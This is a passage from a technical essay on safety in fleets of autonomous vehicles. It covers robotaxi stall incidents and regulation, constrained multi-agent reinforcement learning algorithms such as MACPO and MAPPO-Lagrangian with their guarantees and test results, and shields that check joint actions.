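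He labels this as speculation and offers two other explanations. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connection, as several experts suspected at the time, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports neither. It describes a backlog, which fits Smith's point about managing requests, but it does not mention robotaxis trapping one another. Waymo lists waiting behind another stationary vehicle among the possible reasons for its 1,593 stops, but does not say how often this happened or how many of those vehicles were other Waymo cars. A quarter of the incidents in the SFMTA's records involved more than one driverless car, which is consistent with Smith's observation, though cars can stop near each other without blocking each other.

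Waymo's records of where and when each car stopped could probably settle the question. San Francisco has asked for that information, partly to find patterns that would help it plan for disasters.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

When a self-driving car can't resolve a situation, it usually stops and requests help, and some safety filters for connected cars also use braking to a standstill as their formal fallback. Stopping keeps the car from driving into cross traffic, but it can harm other people, such as a patient whose ambulance is delayed. A cost function that counts only collisions would miss this harm, as well as the deadlock between two cars at a junction.

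Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard SAE J3016 should set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the stable state that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. If a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably classify it as level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, rather than level 4, which does not. Such a minimum would stop companies from treating every standstill as a safe outcome, though engineers would still have to work out how to get a car out of a jammed junction.

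Waymo told the hearing that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. The fleet could still be fragile in an emergency, because crash rates don't measure whether cars fail together. Suppose each of 800 cars stalls for an hour on one day in 800. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls per day, and the chance that ten or more stall on the same day is about one in nine million. If one cause stops them all, the average is still one stall per day, but all 800 cars stall together on one day in 800, which would paralyse the city.

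### Waymo's changes

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. A company representative later explained that cars in such a region do not need to contact remote assistance about dark signals at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also promised better emergency planning and updated training for emergency crews. At the hearing, it described more training for the people who answer its emergency line and a system for prioritizing problems.

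Removing the requests is a sensible response to the queue because it works immediately and does not require more staff. It also adds a new dependency that the cars share, so if someone marks the wrong region, every car there may become less cautious at once. The change addresses only dark signals, and other events can stop a fleet in other ways.

### Other fleets and other causes

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Nobody was injured, although Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles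 hitting stopped cars from behind.

Police suspected a system failure, and an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Industry insiders cited by EVMagz thought the cars might have stopped as a built-in safety response. If so, the fallback put passengers at risk by leaving them in fast traffic. The initial fault seems to have been inside the company's own system, unlike in San Francisco, so watching for power cuts would not have helped.

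Waymo cars blocked traffic again in 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge in holiday traffic in July and blocked the road for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused jams on flooded streets on 18 November before the company paused its service. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one of them stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. When more storms approached a few days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in advance, which is an effective precaution against storms but not against earthquakes, which can't be forecast.

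A shared flaw can also make cars keep going when they should stop. In one incident, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions of this kind (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The cause is not public, but cars with the same software could easily misread a closure in the same way. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city, which was reasonable if all its cars might have the same flaw.

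### What regulators did

After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance and then called for a federal investigation.

California went further with rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, report when their cars become immobilised, and direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet, which would cap the number of cars that one fault can stop.

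The 30-second rule addresses the hours dispatchers spent on hold. The two-minute rule would help with cars that can still move, but a robotaxi stuck behind another robotaxi cannot leave a zone even if its operator tells it to. San Francisco had asked the state to go further, with emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. The Public Utilities Commission's draft decision of September 2026, Baker's *Track 1A Decision*, covers matters such as permits and airports and has no section on emergency planning, although the commission is keeping the proceeding open.

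## Training a team under a limit on harm

Engineers can build a limit on harm into training, so that policies learn to stay within it before deployment. Gu and colleagues modelled this as a constrained Markov game, in which each agent's average cost must stay below a threshold. They proposed two algorithms for solving it, MAPPO-Lagrangian and Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO). Both are still the standard baselines for new methods.

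### A price on harm

MAPPO-Lagrangian turns the limit into a price. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the team's expected discounted reward under joint policy $\pi$, $J_i(\pi)$ agent $i$'s expected discounted cost, and $d_i$ its limit. The algorithm looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda_i \ge 0}\ \Big[ J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big) \Big].$$

The number $\lambda_i$, a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of agent $i$'s cost. If the agent is over its limit, a high enough price makes the expression as low as you like, so no such policy can be the solution. If it is under its limit, the minimum comes at a price of zero and only reward counts. Since training can't try every price, it adjusts the price as it goes:

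$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i(\pi) - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises while the agent is over its limit and falls while it is under.

Of the two driving policies described at the start, the careful one reaches its goal on 90 trips in 100 and never crashes, while the hasty one reaches it on 98 and crashes on the other two. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision, their average scores per trip are $0.90$ and $0.98 - 0.02\lambda$. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, the careful policy is under it and the hasty policy has twice the permitted rate. While the penalty is below 4, the hasty policy scores higher, so training favours it and the penalty rises. Once the penalty passes 4, training switches to the careful policy and the penalty falls. The penalty hovers around 4 as training alternates between the two. The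 average collision rate over the whole of training meets the limit, but an engineer who stops at an arbitrary moment has roughly an even chance of keeping the policy that breaks it.

Real networks change gradually, so the swings are usually milder, but the theory doesn't rule them out. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) prove that under a similar rule, the long-run average harm meets the limit provided the penalty per unit of harm doesn't keep growing in proportion to training time. They add that the proof doesn't bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit or show that training settles down.

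Each round of MAPPO-Lagrangian goes as follows:

1. The agents act together for a batch of episodes, using their current policies.
2. Critics estimate two advantages for each recorded action: $A$, how much more reward the team got than expected, and $A^C_i$, how much more cost agent $i$ incurred than expected.
3. The algorithm draws a random order for the agents.
4. Each agent in turn shifts its policy towards actions with a high $A^{\lambda} = A - \lambda_i A^C_i$, in a few small steps, and its price changes after each step.
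5. The critics learn from the batch, and the next round begins.

To keep the steps small, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(q\,A^{\lambda},\ \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A^{\lambda}\big),$$

where $q$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" cuts off any value outside the stated range. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, making it likelier still adds nothing to the score. This is the same PPO step that trained Gigaflow's drivers.

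In Gu and colleagues' version, the penalty weight on harm also resets at the start of each agent's turn and has only five steps to increase. They acknowledge that five steps can be too few early in training.

### Why the agents take turns

Policy changes that would each help a team on their own can harm it when made together. Suppose two cars are waiting at a junction, which gives the team a reward of 0. If one car goes, the reward is 1, and if both go, they crash and the reward is −10. If the cars update their policies at the same time, each calculates that going would raise the reward to 1, so both go and crash. If they update in turn, the first car switches to going, and the second keeps waiting because going would lower the reward from 1 to −10.

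The general rule behind this is an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} A_k(s, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}, a_k).$$

The $k$-th term is what agent $k$'s action adds, given the actions of the agents before it and the usual behaviour of those after it. If each agent in turn makes a change that adds something on average, the total also rises. The recorded data came from the old policies, so the algorithm reweights it. For example, if the first car is now twice as likely to go, each recorded moment in which it went counts double when the second car updates.

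### MACPO's region of small steps

MACPO also updates the agents in turn, but it puts the limit into each update directly. Agent $i$ solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ L^R_i(\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi^{\text{old}}) + L^C_i(\pi_i) \le d_i \quad \text{and} \quad \overline{D}(\pi_i^{\text{old}}, \pi_i) \le \delta.$$

Here $L^R_i$ is the predicted gain in team reward, given the new policies of the agents already updated, and $L^C_i$ is the predicted change in the agent's own cost. Both predictions average advantages over states that the old joint policy visited, so they are reliable only close to that policy. The last condition keeps the agent close by limiting $\overline{D}$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the measure used to keep the anchored cars near a model of human driving. In the simulated walking and running tasks, $\delta$ was 0.0065. For a policy that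 chooses between two actions with equal probability, that allows the probability of one action to rise from 50 to about 56 per cent.

Even this smaller problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so MACPO approximates it. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ and $b$ the directions in which predicted reward and cost rise fastest, $c$ the current cost minus the limit, and $H$ a matrix that describes how quickly the policy changes as the weights do. The agent then solves

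$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta,$$

and the best direction is $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$ for some $\nu \ge 0$. So MACPO has a price on cost as well. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the difference is that it solves for a new price at every update instead of carrying a running one.

The algorithm then checks the step against the recorded batch. If the limit is 5, the current cost is 4.5 and the full step would add 0.8, MACPO rejects it and tries a shorter one. If the shorter step adds 0.4, MACPO accepts it as long as reward also improves. When no acceptable step exists, typically because the agent is already over its limit, MACPO makes one update aimed only at lowering cost.

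### What the guarantee assumes

Gu and colleagues prove a strong theorem about an idealised form of this procedure: every new joint policy earns at least as much as the last, and every agent stays within its limits throughout training. The proof rests on a bound on how far cost can rise in one round,

$$J_i(\pi^{\text{new}}) \le J_i(\pi^{\text{old}}) + L^C_i(\pi_i^{\text{new}}) + M_i \sum_k D^{\max}(\pi_k^{\text{old}}, \pi_k^{\text{new}}), \qquad M_i = \frac{4\gamma \max |A^C_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

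where $D^{\max}$ is the largest divergence at any state. The last term covers the error in the prediction, and it is enormous. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, and a largest cost advantage of 1, $M_i$ is 39,600. A single agent that moves by 0.0065 could then, as far as the bound can tell, raise the cost by 257. The limits in the walking and running tasks were between 0.2 and 10. Steps small enough for the theorem to say anything would be hundreds or thousands of times smaller, and training would hardly move. The practical algorithm therefore drops the term.

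The theorem also requires exact advantages for every state and action, and a starting policy that already meets the limits. The experiments had neither. Zheng and colleagues say practical updates don't guarantee safety on every run because of sampling error, the approximations and the finite search for a step length. The theoretical support for MAPPO-Lagrangian is even weaker. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with the same lead author as the algorithms, says MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

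The proof also seems to have a gap that matters for teams. The prediction $L^C_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own new policy. For example, a parked car might incur a cost whenever another car hits it. Nothing the parked car does affects the risk, so its cost advantages are all zero, which makes $M_i$ zero, and the bound implies that its expected cost cannot rise whatever the other cars learn. But the cost does rise if another car starts driving into it. The faulty step replaces the advantage of the joint action with the advantage of one agent's action.

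The practical check has the same weakness. Suppose two agents share a team cost of 4 with a limit of 5, and each proposes a change that would add 1. In the condition as Gu and colleagues print it, each agent checks only its own change against the cost from before the round began. Both changes pass, and together they can raise the cost to 6. The next round would correct this, which makes it tolerable in a simulator, but the check doesn't guarantee safety at every iteration.

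### How the algorithms did in tests

In their experiments, Gu and colleagues divided the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. In one task, a four-legged robot had to walk down a corridor and incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which it was less than 1.8 metres from a wall or had toppled over. In other tasks, a running robot had to keep clear of moving bombs, and two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole. Across five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started with unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero, while three algorithms without constraints went far over the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO. The best unconstrained algorithm, HAPPO, earned at least as much as either on every task.

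That was good evidence that the methods can work, but not much evidence about traffic. The agents were parts of one body, such as its front and back legs, while vehicles from different manufacturers have to share the road.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Zheng and colleagues gave six agents control over the traffic entering a city centre from six surrounding districts, with a limit of about 8,786 vehicles in the centre. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both kept the centre below the limit almost all the time. But vehicles completed only 47.6 per cent as many trips under MACPO as under MAPPO, the version without constraints, and only 42.5 per cent as many under MAPPO-Lagrangian. Total time spent in the network rose by 5 to 6 per cent, so vehicles were still queueing, but in places the limit didn't cover.

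Zheng and colleagues' own method, which divides the penalty among agents according to their influence, kept 71.4 per cent of the trips. Their traffic results don't support their explanation that the older algorithms can't identify which agent is responsible, though I would expect that to matter in general. A variant that split the penalty equally kept 78.6 per cent, with nearly as little overloading, as long as it penalised the episode's worst overload and not every overloaded step. How the penalty was counted seems to have mattered more here than how it was divided. The rule for adjusting the penalty's weight also mattered. When the researchers replaced fixed steps with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, that same variant overloaded the centre as much as if there had been no constraint.

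In a task that required pushing a load past one obstacle, MACPO never reached the goal. MAPPO-Lagrangian delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 7.0 per cent of episodes, no better than unconstrained MAPPO's 8.8 per cent.

A low safety cost can also mean that the team has learned very little. Shmueli and Shperberg trained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots with a speed limit. After a million steps, the costs were close to zero because the robots had barely learned to move. On one four-legged robot, MACPO earned a reward of 268 and MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 439. The researchers' own method, which trains mostly inside a learned simulator, earned 1,836 and still met the limit on average.

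Another test set limits on casualties in StarCraft battles, with up to five million steps of training. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of the 12 limits that allowed some losses, and MACPO met 5. When the limit was zero, MAPPO-Lagrangian met it on 1 of 12 maps and MACPO on none.

It is hard to set the weight on cost by hand. In battles of eight against eight, Shmueli and Shperberg's learner lost 5.28 units on average and won 63 per cent of battles when cost had no weight. With cost and reward weighted equally, it lost 1.75 units and won 97 per cent. When cost was weighted five times as heavily as reward, the agents avoided fighting and won no battles. They hid even though the cost function counts survivors as lost if enemies remain, so hiding incurred the same cost as losing all eight units.

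### The same average, different harm

Even an algorithm that met its limit perfectly would control only the average harm, and the example of teams A and B showed that the same average can come from many small collisions or a few pile-ups. If their accidents became ten times as frequent, then over 1,000 episodes team A would have 100 single-car collisions and team B would have 10 ten-car pile-ups. Both teams would have a mean cost of 0.1 damaged cars per episode, so MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian would treat them as equally safe.

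The pile-ups are also harder to notice during training. Each of Gu and colleagues' batches held 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. A batch that size would contain none of the first team's collisions about 19 per cent of the time, and none of the second team's pile-ups about 85 per cent of the time. The second team would therefore look safe in most rounds, and a penalty weight updated each round would keep falling until a batch included a pile-up, when it would rise sharply.

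A limit of zero would reject both teams, but it causes a problem for methods that adjust a penalty on harm during training. Harm is never negative, so it can't fall below a limit of zero, and the penalty can only rise or stay the same. After enough accidents the penalty outweighs any reward, and the safest behavior left to learn is to do nothing. In work presented at the 2025 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Zhang, So and colleagues define safety as zero violations and report that algorithms built for average limits train unstably under that definition. They rewrite the problem in epigraph form, which adds a target for task performance and searches for the best target the team can reach without a violation. They also prove that each robot can solve its own part of the problem.

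### Constraints that hold at all times

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, raise a second objection to average limits, which is that a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. It can stop before an obstacle 40 metres ahead, but it will hit one 20 metres ahead, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Rewarding the car for good driving in the second state makes no sense, because no action there is safe.

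To tell these states apart, they define a safety value. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, here the distance to the obstacle, where a negative number means a violation. If the agents follow a joint safety policy $\pi_h$ from state $x$ and pass through states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, the safety value is the worst discounted margin along the way:

$$V_h(x) = \min_{t}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t).$$

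When the limit is on average harm, discounting gives harm far in the future almost no weight. Here, discounting changes the size of $V_h$ but never its sign, so a single violation at any future time makes $V_h$ negative. The states where $V_h$ is zero or more form a controlled invariant set, which means that a team in one of these states can stay safe forever by following $\pi_h$.

Each agent learns two policies. Its safety policy tries only to make $V_h$ as large as possible. Its task policy pursues reward, but inside the safe set it may use only actions from

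$$U_i(x, u_{-i}) = \{\,u_i : V_h(\text{next state}) \ge 0\,\},$$

where $u_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Outside the safe set it copies the safety policy and tries to get back. The agents again update in turn. For ten cars with five actions each, that means comparing 50 actions per state instead of nearly ten million joint ones.

Taking turns can lead the method to class a state as unsafe although a safe joint action exists. For example, two drones carrying a beam towards a wall might clear it only if both climb at once, because the beam slips if one climbs alone. Neither drone can improve the outcome by changing only its own action, so the safety policies may settle on flying level. Li and Azizan prove that training reaches a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy within the permitted actions, but they don't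 claim to find the largest possible safe set.

The proof assumes that the current state and the joint action fully determine the next state, and that the algorithm calculates every value exactly. Nobody can list all the permitted actions for robots that move continuously, so the practical version estimates $V_h$ with neural networks and enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. This brings back a penalty, though it now applies to a much better measure of danger. Li and Azizan report higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier methods, which is plausible, but the guarantee that the constraint always holds applies only to the exact version. An engineer who needs it to hold on the road would still want a filter that checks actions at every step. The set of permitted actions also depends on what the partners do, so a car from another manufacturer could leave no permitted action.

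### Learning the distribution of cost

Another reply keeps a limit on each trip's total cost but looks at bad trips instead of average ones. Liu and colleagues, whose algorithm WCMASAC limits conditional value-at-risk, replace the usual cost critic. An ordinary critic outputs one number, the expected cost. Theirs estimates a set of quantiles, such as the cost that 90 or 99 per cent of outcomes stay below. From these it calculates the average over the worst fraction $\omega$:

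$$\text{CVaR}_{\omega}(C_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C_i \mid C_i \ge F^{-1}(1-\omega)\,\big] \le d_i,$$

where $F^{-1}(1-\omega)$ is the cost that a share $1-\omega$ of outcomes do not exceed. A multiplier then prices this tail average in place of the mean.

The choice of $\omega$ affects whether the measure can tell the two teams above apart. It can over the worst 1 per cent of episodes. Over the worst 10 per cent, both teams average exactly one damaged car, so the measure can't distinguish them, and neither can the mean. However, a smaller $\omega$ gives the critic fewer examples to learn from.

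Liu and colleagues also reward the agents for acting somewhat randomly, because they think cautious algorithms like MACPO stop exploring too early and converge on poor policies. They recognise that this can lead individual agents to exceed their limits, so they use the tail constraint to prevent this.

Their proof that training converges assumes that the team's risk is a weighted sum of separate terms, one per agent. This assumption fails at the junction, though they say it fits most cooperative tasks. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0. If the cost were $f(\text{northbound action}) + g(\text{eastbound action})$, the costs of "both go" and "both wait" would have to add up to the same total as the costs of "only northbound goes" and "only eastbound goes", since each total contains the same four terms. But the first total is 1 and the second is 0, so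 no weights can make the assumption hold. The critic in the actual algorithm takes in the joint action and may well learn the interaction, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### When some observations are wrong

All these methods train with observations that are correct, if incomplete. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) took trained policies and added small errors to what some of the agents observed. Six agents shared control of a simulated robot hand that had to turn an object. The table shows the average cost and reward per episode when three of the six received wrong observations. The researchers selected the "harmful errors" for their ability to raise the cost.

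| Algorithm | Cost, no errors | Cost, random errors | Cost, harmful errors | Reward, no errors | Reward, harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |

MACPO's result is the most worrying for ordinary engineering. Random noise alone nearly doubled its cost, and errors designed to do harm added almost nothing more, so a cheap, noisy sensor could do about as much damage as an attack. MACPO also had by far the highest cost when every observation was correct, even though it has the stronger theory of Gu and colleagues' two algorithms.

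By contrast, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero under random noise, whether one, two or three agents were affected, so an engineer who ran only that test would have concluded that it was robust. Training WCMASAC to focus on the worst outcomes gave it no obvious protection either, and that training used only correct observations.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. If $m$ agents have wrong observations at one step, the expected cost from state $s$ onwards rises by at most

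$$2\,m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\,\Big(p(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest error, $L$ is how sharply a policy's actions can change when its observation changes, $c$ bounds one agent's influence on the cost, and $p(s)$ is the highest probability with which any joint action leads from $s$ to an unsafe state. The bound doubles when the error doubles, but quadruples when the number of affected agents doubles, roughly because more affected agents make the joint action more likely to change and make a change add more to the cost. When the errors continue for a whole episode, the bound has another term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$.

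This bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. It grows ninefold when the number of affected agents rises from one to three, but the measured increase in cost grew only about 2.6 times for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 3.2 times for WCMASAC and 1.6 times for MACPO. Still, if harm grew roughly as fast as the bound, a fault that blinded ten cars at once could do ten times as much harm as the same fault in ten cars on ten different days. Such a shared fault is realistic, for example when cars with identical cameras drive into the same low sun.

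Monitoring the reward, as many engineers would, would not have revealed the problem here. With harmful errors, all three teams earned slightly more reward than normal, although the differences were well within the variation between episodes. The reward in this task is for turning the object, and a constraint usually keeps a policy from earning some of the reward it otherwise could, so violating the constraint may well increase the reward. Similarly, a delivery fleet could become more punctual as its cars began to pass too close to cyclists.

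Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring cost as well as reward, and comparing the cost that the critic predicts with the cost that occurs. This is easy in a simulator, where the true distance between any two objects is known. On a road, the monitor has to measure near misses with sensors, and if those same sensors gave the policy misleading data, the cost will look normal too. A useful monitor therefore needs its own source of data, like the one the cameras provided for the speed-limit signs on I-24, and even then it detects harm only after it has begun.

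## Shields that check the team's joint action

A shield, unlike a monitor, acts before any harm occurs. It checks the team's joint action before the agents carry it out, and replaces the action if it could lead to a violation. The idea comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small checker to circuits that are too complex to verify in full. The checker enforces a few critical properties, and corrects the circuit's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Bloem and Bettina Könighofer later helped adapt this to a single learning agent, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended it to teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

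### Building a shield

The example has two robots, blue and orange, in a corridor of six cells. At each time step, a robot can move left, move right or stay. Building and using the shield takes four steps.

1. **Write the rule.** The engineer states it in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. Let $d$ be the number of blue's cell minus the number of orange's. The core of the rule is $\Box\,\neg(d = 0)$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robots must never be in the same cell. The full rule also forbids neighbouring robots from moving into each other or swapping places.
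2. **Make a finite model.** The model lists which distances can follow each joint action. It can leave out rewards and most of the map, because it only has to predict violations.
3. **Solve a game.** The shield chooses a joint action, and an opponent chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. Starting from $W_0$, the set of all states that satisfy the rule, the calculation repeatedly removes states from which the shield can't guarantee staying inside the set:

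$$W_{k+1} = \{\,s \in W_k : \text{some joint action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_k\,\}.$$

When a round removes nothing, what remains is the winning set.

4. **Correct actions at run time.** If a joint action could lead out of the winning set, the shield substitutes one that can't, changing as few robots' actions as possible.

Suppose blue is in cell 2, orange is in cell 4, and both try to enter cell 3. That would make $d = 0$, so the shield changes one of the actions, for instance by making orange stay. Blue is now in cell 3. If orange tries to move left again while blue stays, the shield makes orange stay again. During training, orange also receives a penalty each time the shield changes its action, so it learns to propose other actions.

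In this corridor, every state with the robots in different cells is in the winning set, because both robots can always stay put. Momentum makes the set smaller. The car that is 20 metres from an obstacle and needs 25 metres to stop hasn't broken a rule yet, but it is already outside the winning set. Li and Azizan's safety value is based on the same distinction, but it is an estimate, whereas a shield computes the winning set exactly for its model.

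The guarantee doesn't depend on what the policies have learned, which is also true of the fixed rules around a traffic signal. Even random policies can't break the rule as long as the model is right.

### One shield or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four grid maps, where two robots had to reach their targets without colliding. A robot lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The table compares the CQ-learning algorithm on its own, with one central shield, and with several shields that each cover a block of 3 by 3 cells. The figures are averages from tests after 1,000 training episodes.

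| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, several shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both kinds of shield eliminated collisions. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because removing unsafe actions made learning more stable. Raising the penalty for collisions was less effective than shielding. With a simpler algorithm, in which each robot learned independently, higher penalties did not eliminate collisions, and on two maps the robots stopped heading for their targets.

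A central shield is practical only for very small teams, because its model has to cover every combination of positions. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 cells, so two robots have $100^2$ = 10,000 joint positions, and five have $100^5$ = 10 billion. Recording only the robots' positions relative to each other reduces the count to 361 for two robots, but five robots still have about 1.7 billion arrangements. A finer grid increases these counts, which is one reason filters for continuous motion don't use a grid. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two robots on their maps.

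Several small shields can cover more robots than a single shield can, since each handles only the robots in its own area. With four agents crossing an open space, a deep MARL algorithm without a shield had about 207 collisions over 20,000 training episodes in one task and 14,419 in another. With several shields it had none, but it earned less reward in the second task.

A robot can cross the border between two areas only if both areas' shields accept the move, and otherwise it waits. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that robots can get stuck at the border even when crossing would be safe, because neither shield has information about the other's area. It proposes shields that merge when robots come close and split when they separate. However, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and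 Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that these merging shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety indefinitely.

### Shields that need no messages

All these shields must receive the intended actions of several robots before any robot moves. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes that requirement by giving each agent its own shield. Any combination of individually permitted actions must be safe, and each agent must be able to track its shield's state without being told what the others did.

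At the junction with one northbound and one eastbound car, a central shield would permit three joint actions: both wait, only the northbound car goes, or only the eastbound car goes. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action, say both waiting, and tries to add individual actions. It first permits the northbound car to go, since the only combination this adds is safe. It then rejects letting the eastbound car go as well, because both could then go at once. The northbound car now has the right of way, and the right-of-way convention, which the two training runs left implicit in the policies, is explicit in the shields.

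On the grid maps, the central shield permitted 23.3 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the separate shields permitted 22.1. Rewards were also mostly similar. In another test, two agents with momentum started from random places and observed only their relative positions. They broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes without a shield, but never broke it with separate shields and earned more than twice the reward.

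This method doesn't solve the problem of growth, because it starts with a central shield. It also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant facts. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) dropped this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. When agents observe different things, no algorithm can find a shield in every case where one exists. Their algorithm turns the choice of permitted actions into a logic problem for a standard solver, and it sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

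The method was tested on agents that can see only adjacent squares, must move at every step, and carry a torch that reveals the other agent if it is nearby. The agents had to give up more reward for safety when they could see less. On a 6-by-6 grid, agents whose shields had one step of memory earned a reward of 74.9 when the torch took three steps to recharge, but only 30.0 when it took six. Unshielded agents earned about 83 in both cases, with five to seven violations per 100 episodes.

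### Relying on promises

An agent can do more if its shield can rely on certain behaviour from the other agents. Brorholt and colleagues show this with a line of cars, each of which must keep between 0 and 200 metres from the car in front. A middle car can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind won't hit it, and that car's shield guarantees this. The chain of guarantees starts with the last car, because it has no car behind it.

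Building a separate shield for each car takes much less computation than building one central shield. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped building a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. After they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to build and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full problem, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

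The proof requires the promises to follow an order, so that no two agents rely on each other, because circular promises can be worthless. Suppose each car at the junction promises to stay out for as long as the other does. Both cars could then enter at the same moment without breaking their promises.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) found a way to let agents rely on each other by checking all their promises together. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Without promises, a cautious shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, so both cars at the junction must wait. If the eastbound car promises to wait, the northbound car may go.

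For these local promises to add up to safety for the whole team, several conditions must hold:

- The promises together must imply the team's safety rule.
- There must be a set $W$ of states, including the starting state, in which every agent always has at least one permitted action and no combination of permitted actions can lead out of $W$ or break a promise.
- Each agent must be able to work out its own permitted actions from what it observes.
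- All agents must follow the same contract for the whole episode, and the model must be exact in everything that affects safety.

If $R_i(x)$ is the set of actions that agent $i$'s shield permits in state $x$, the second condition requires

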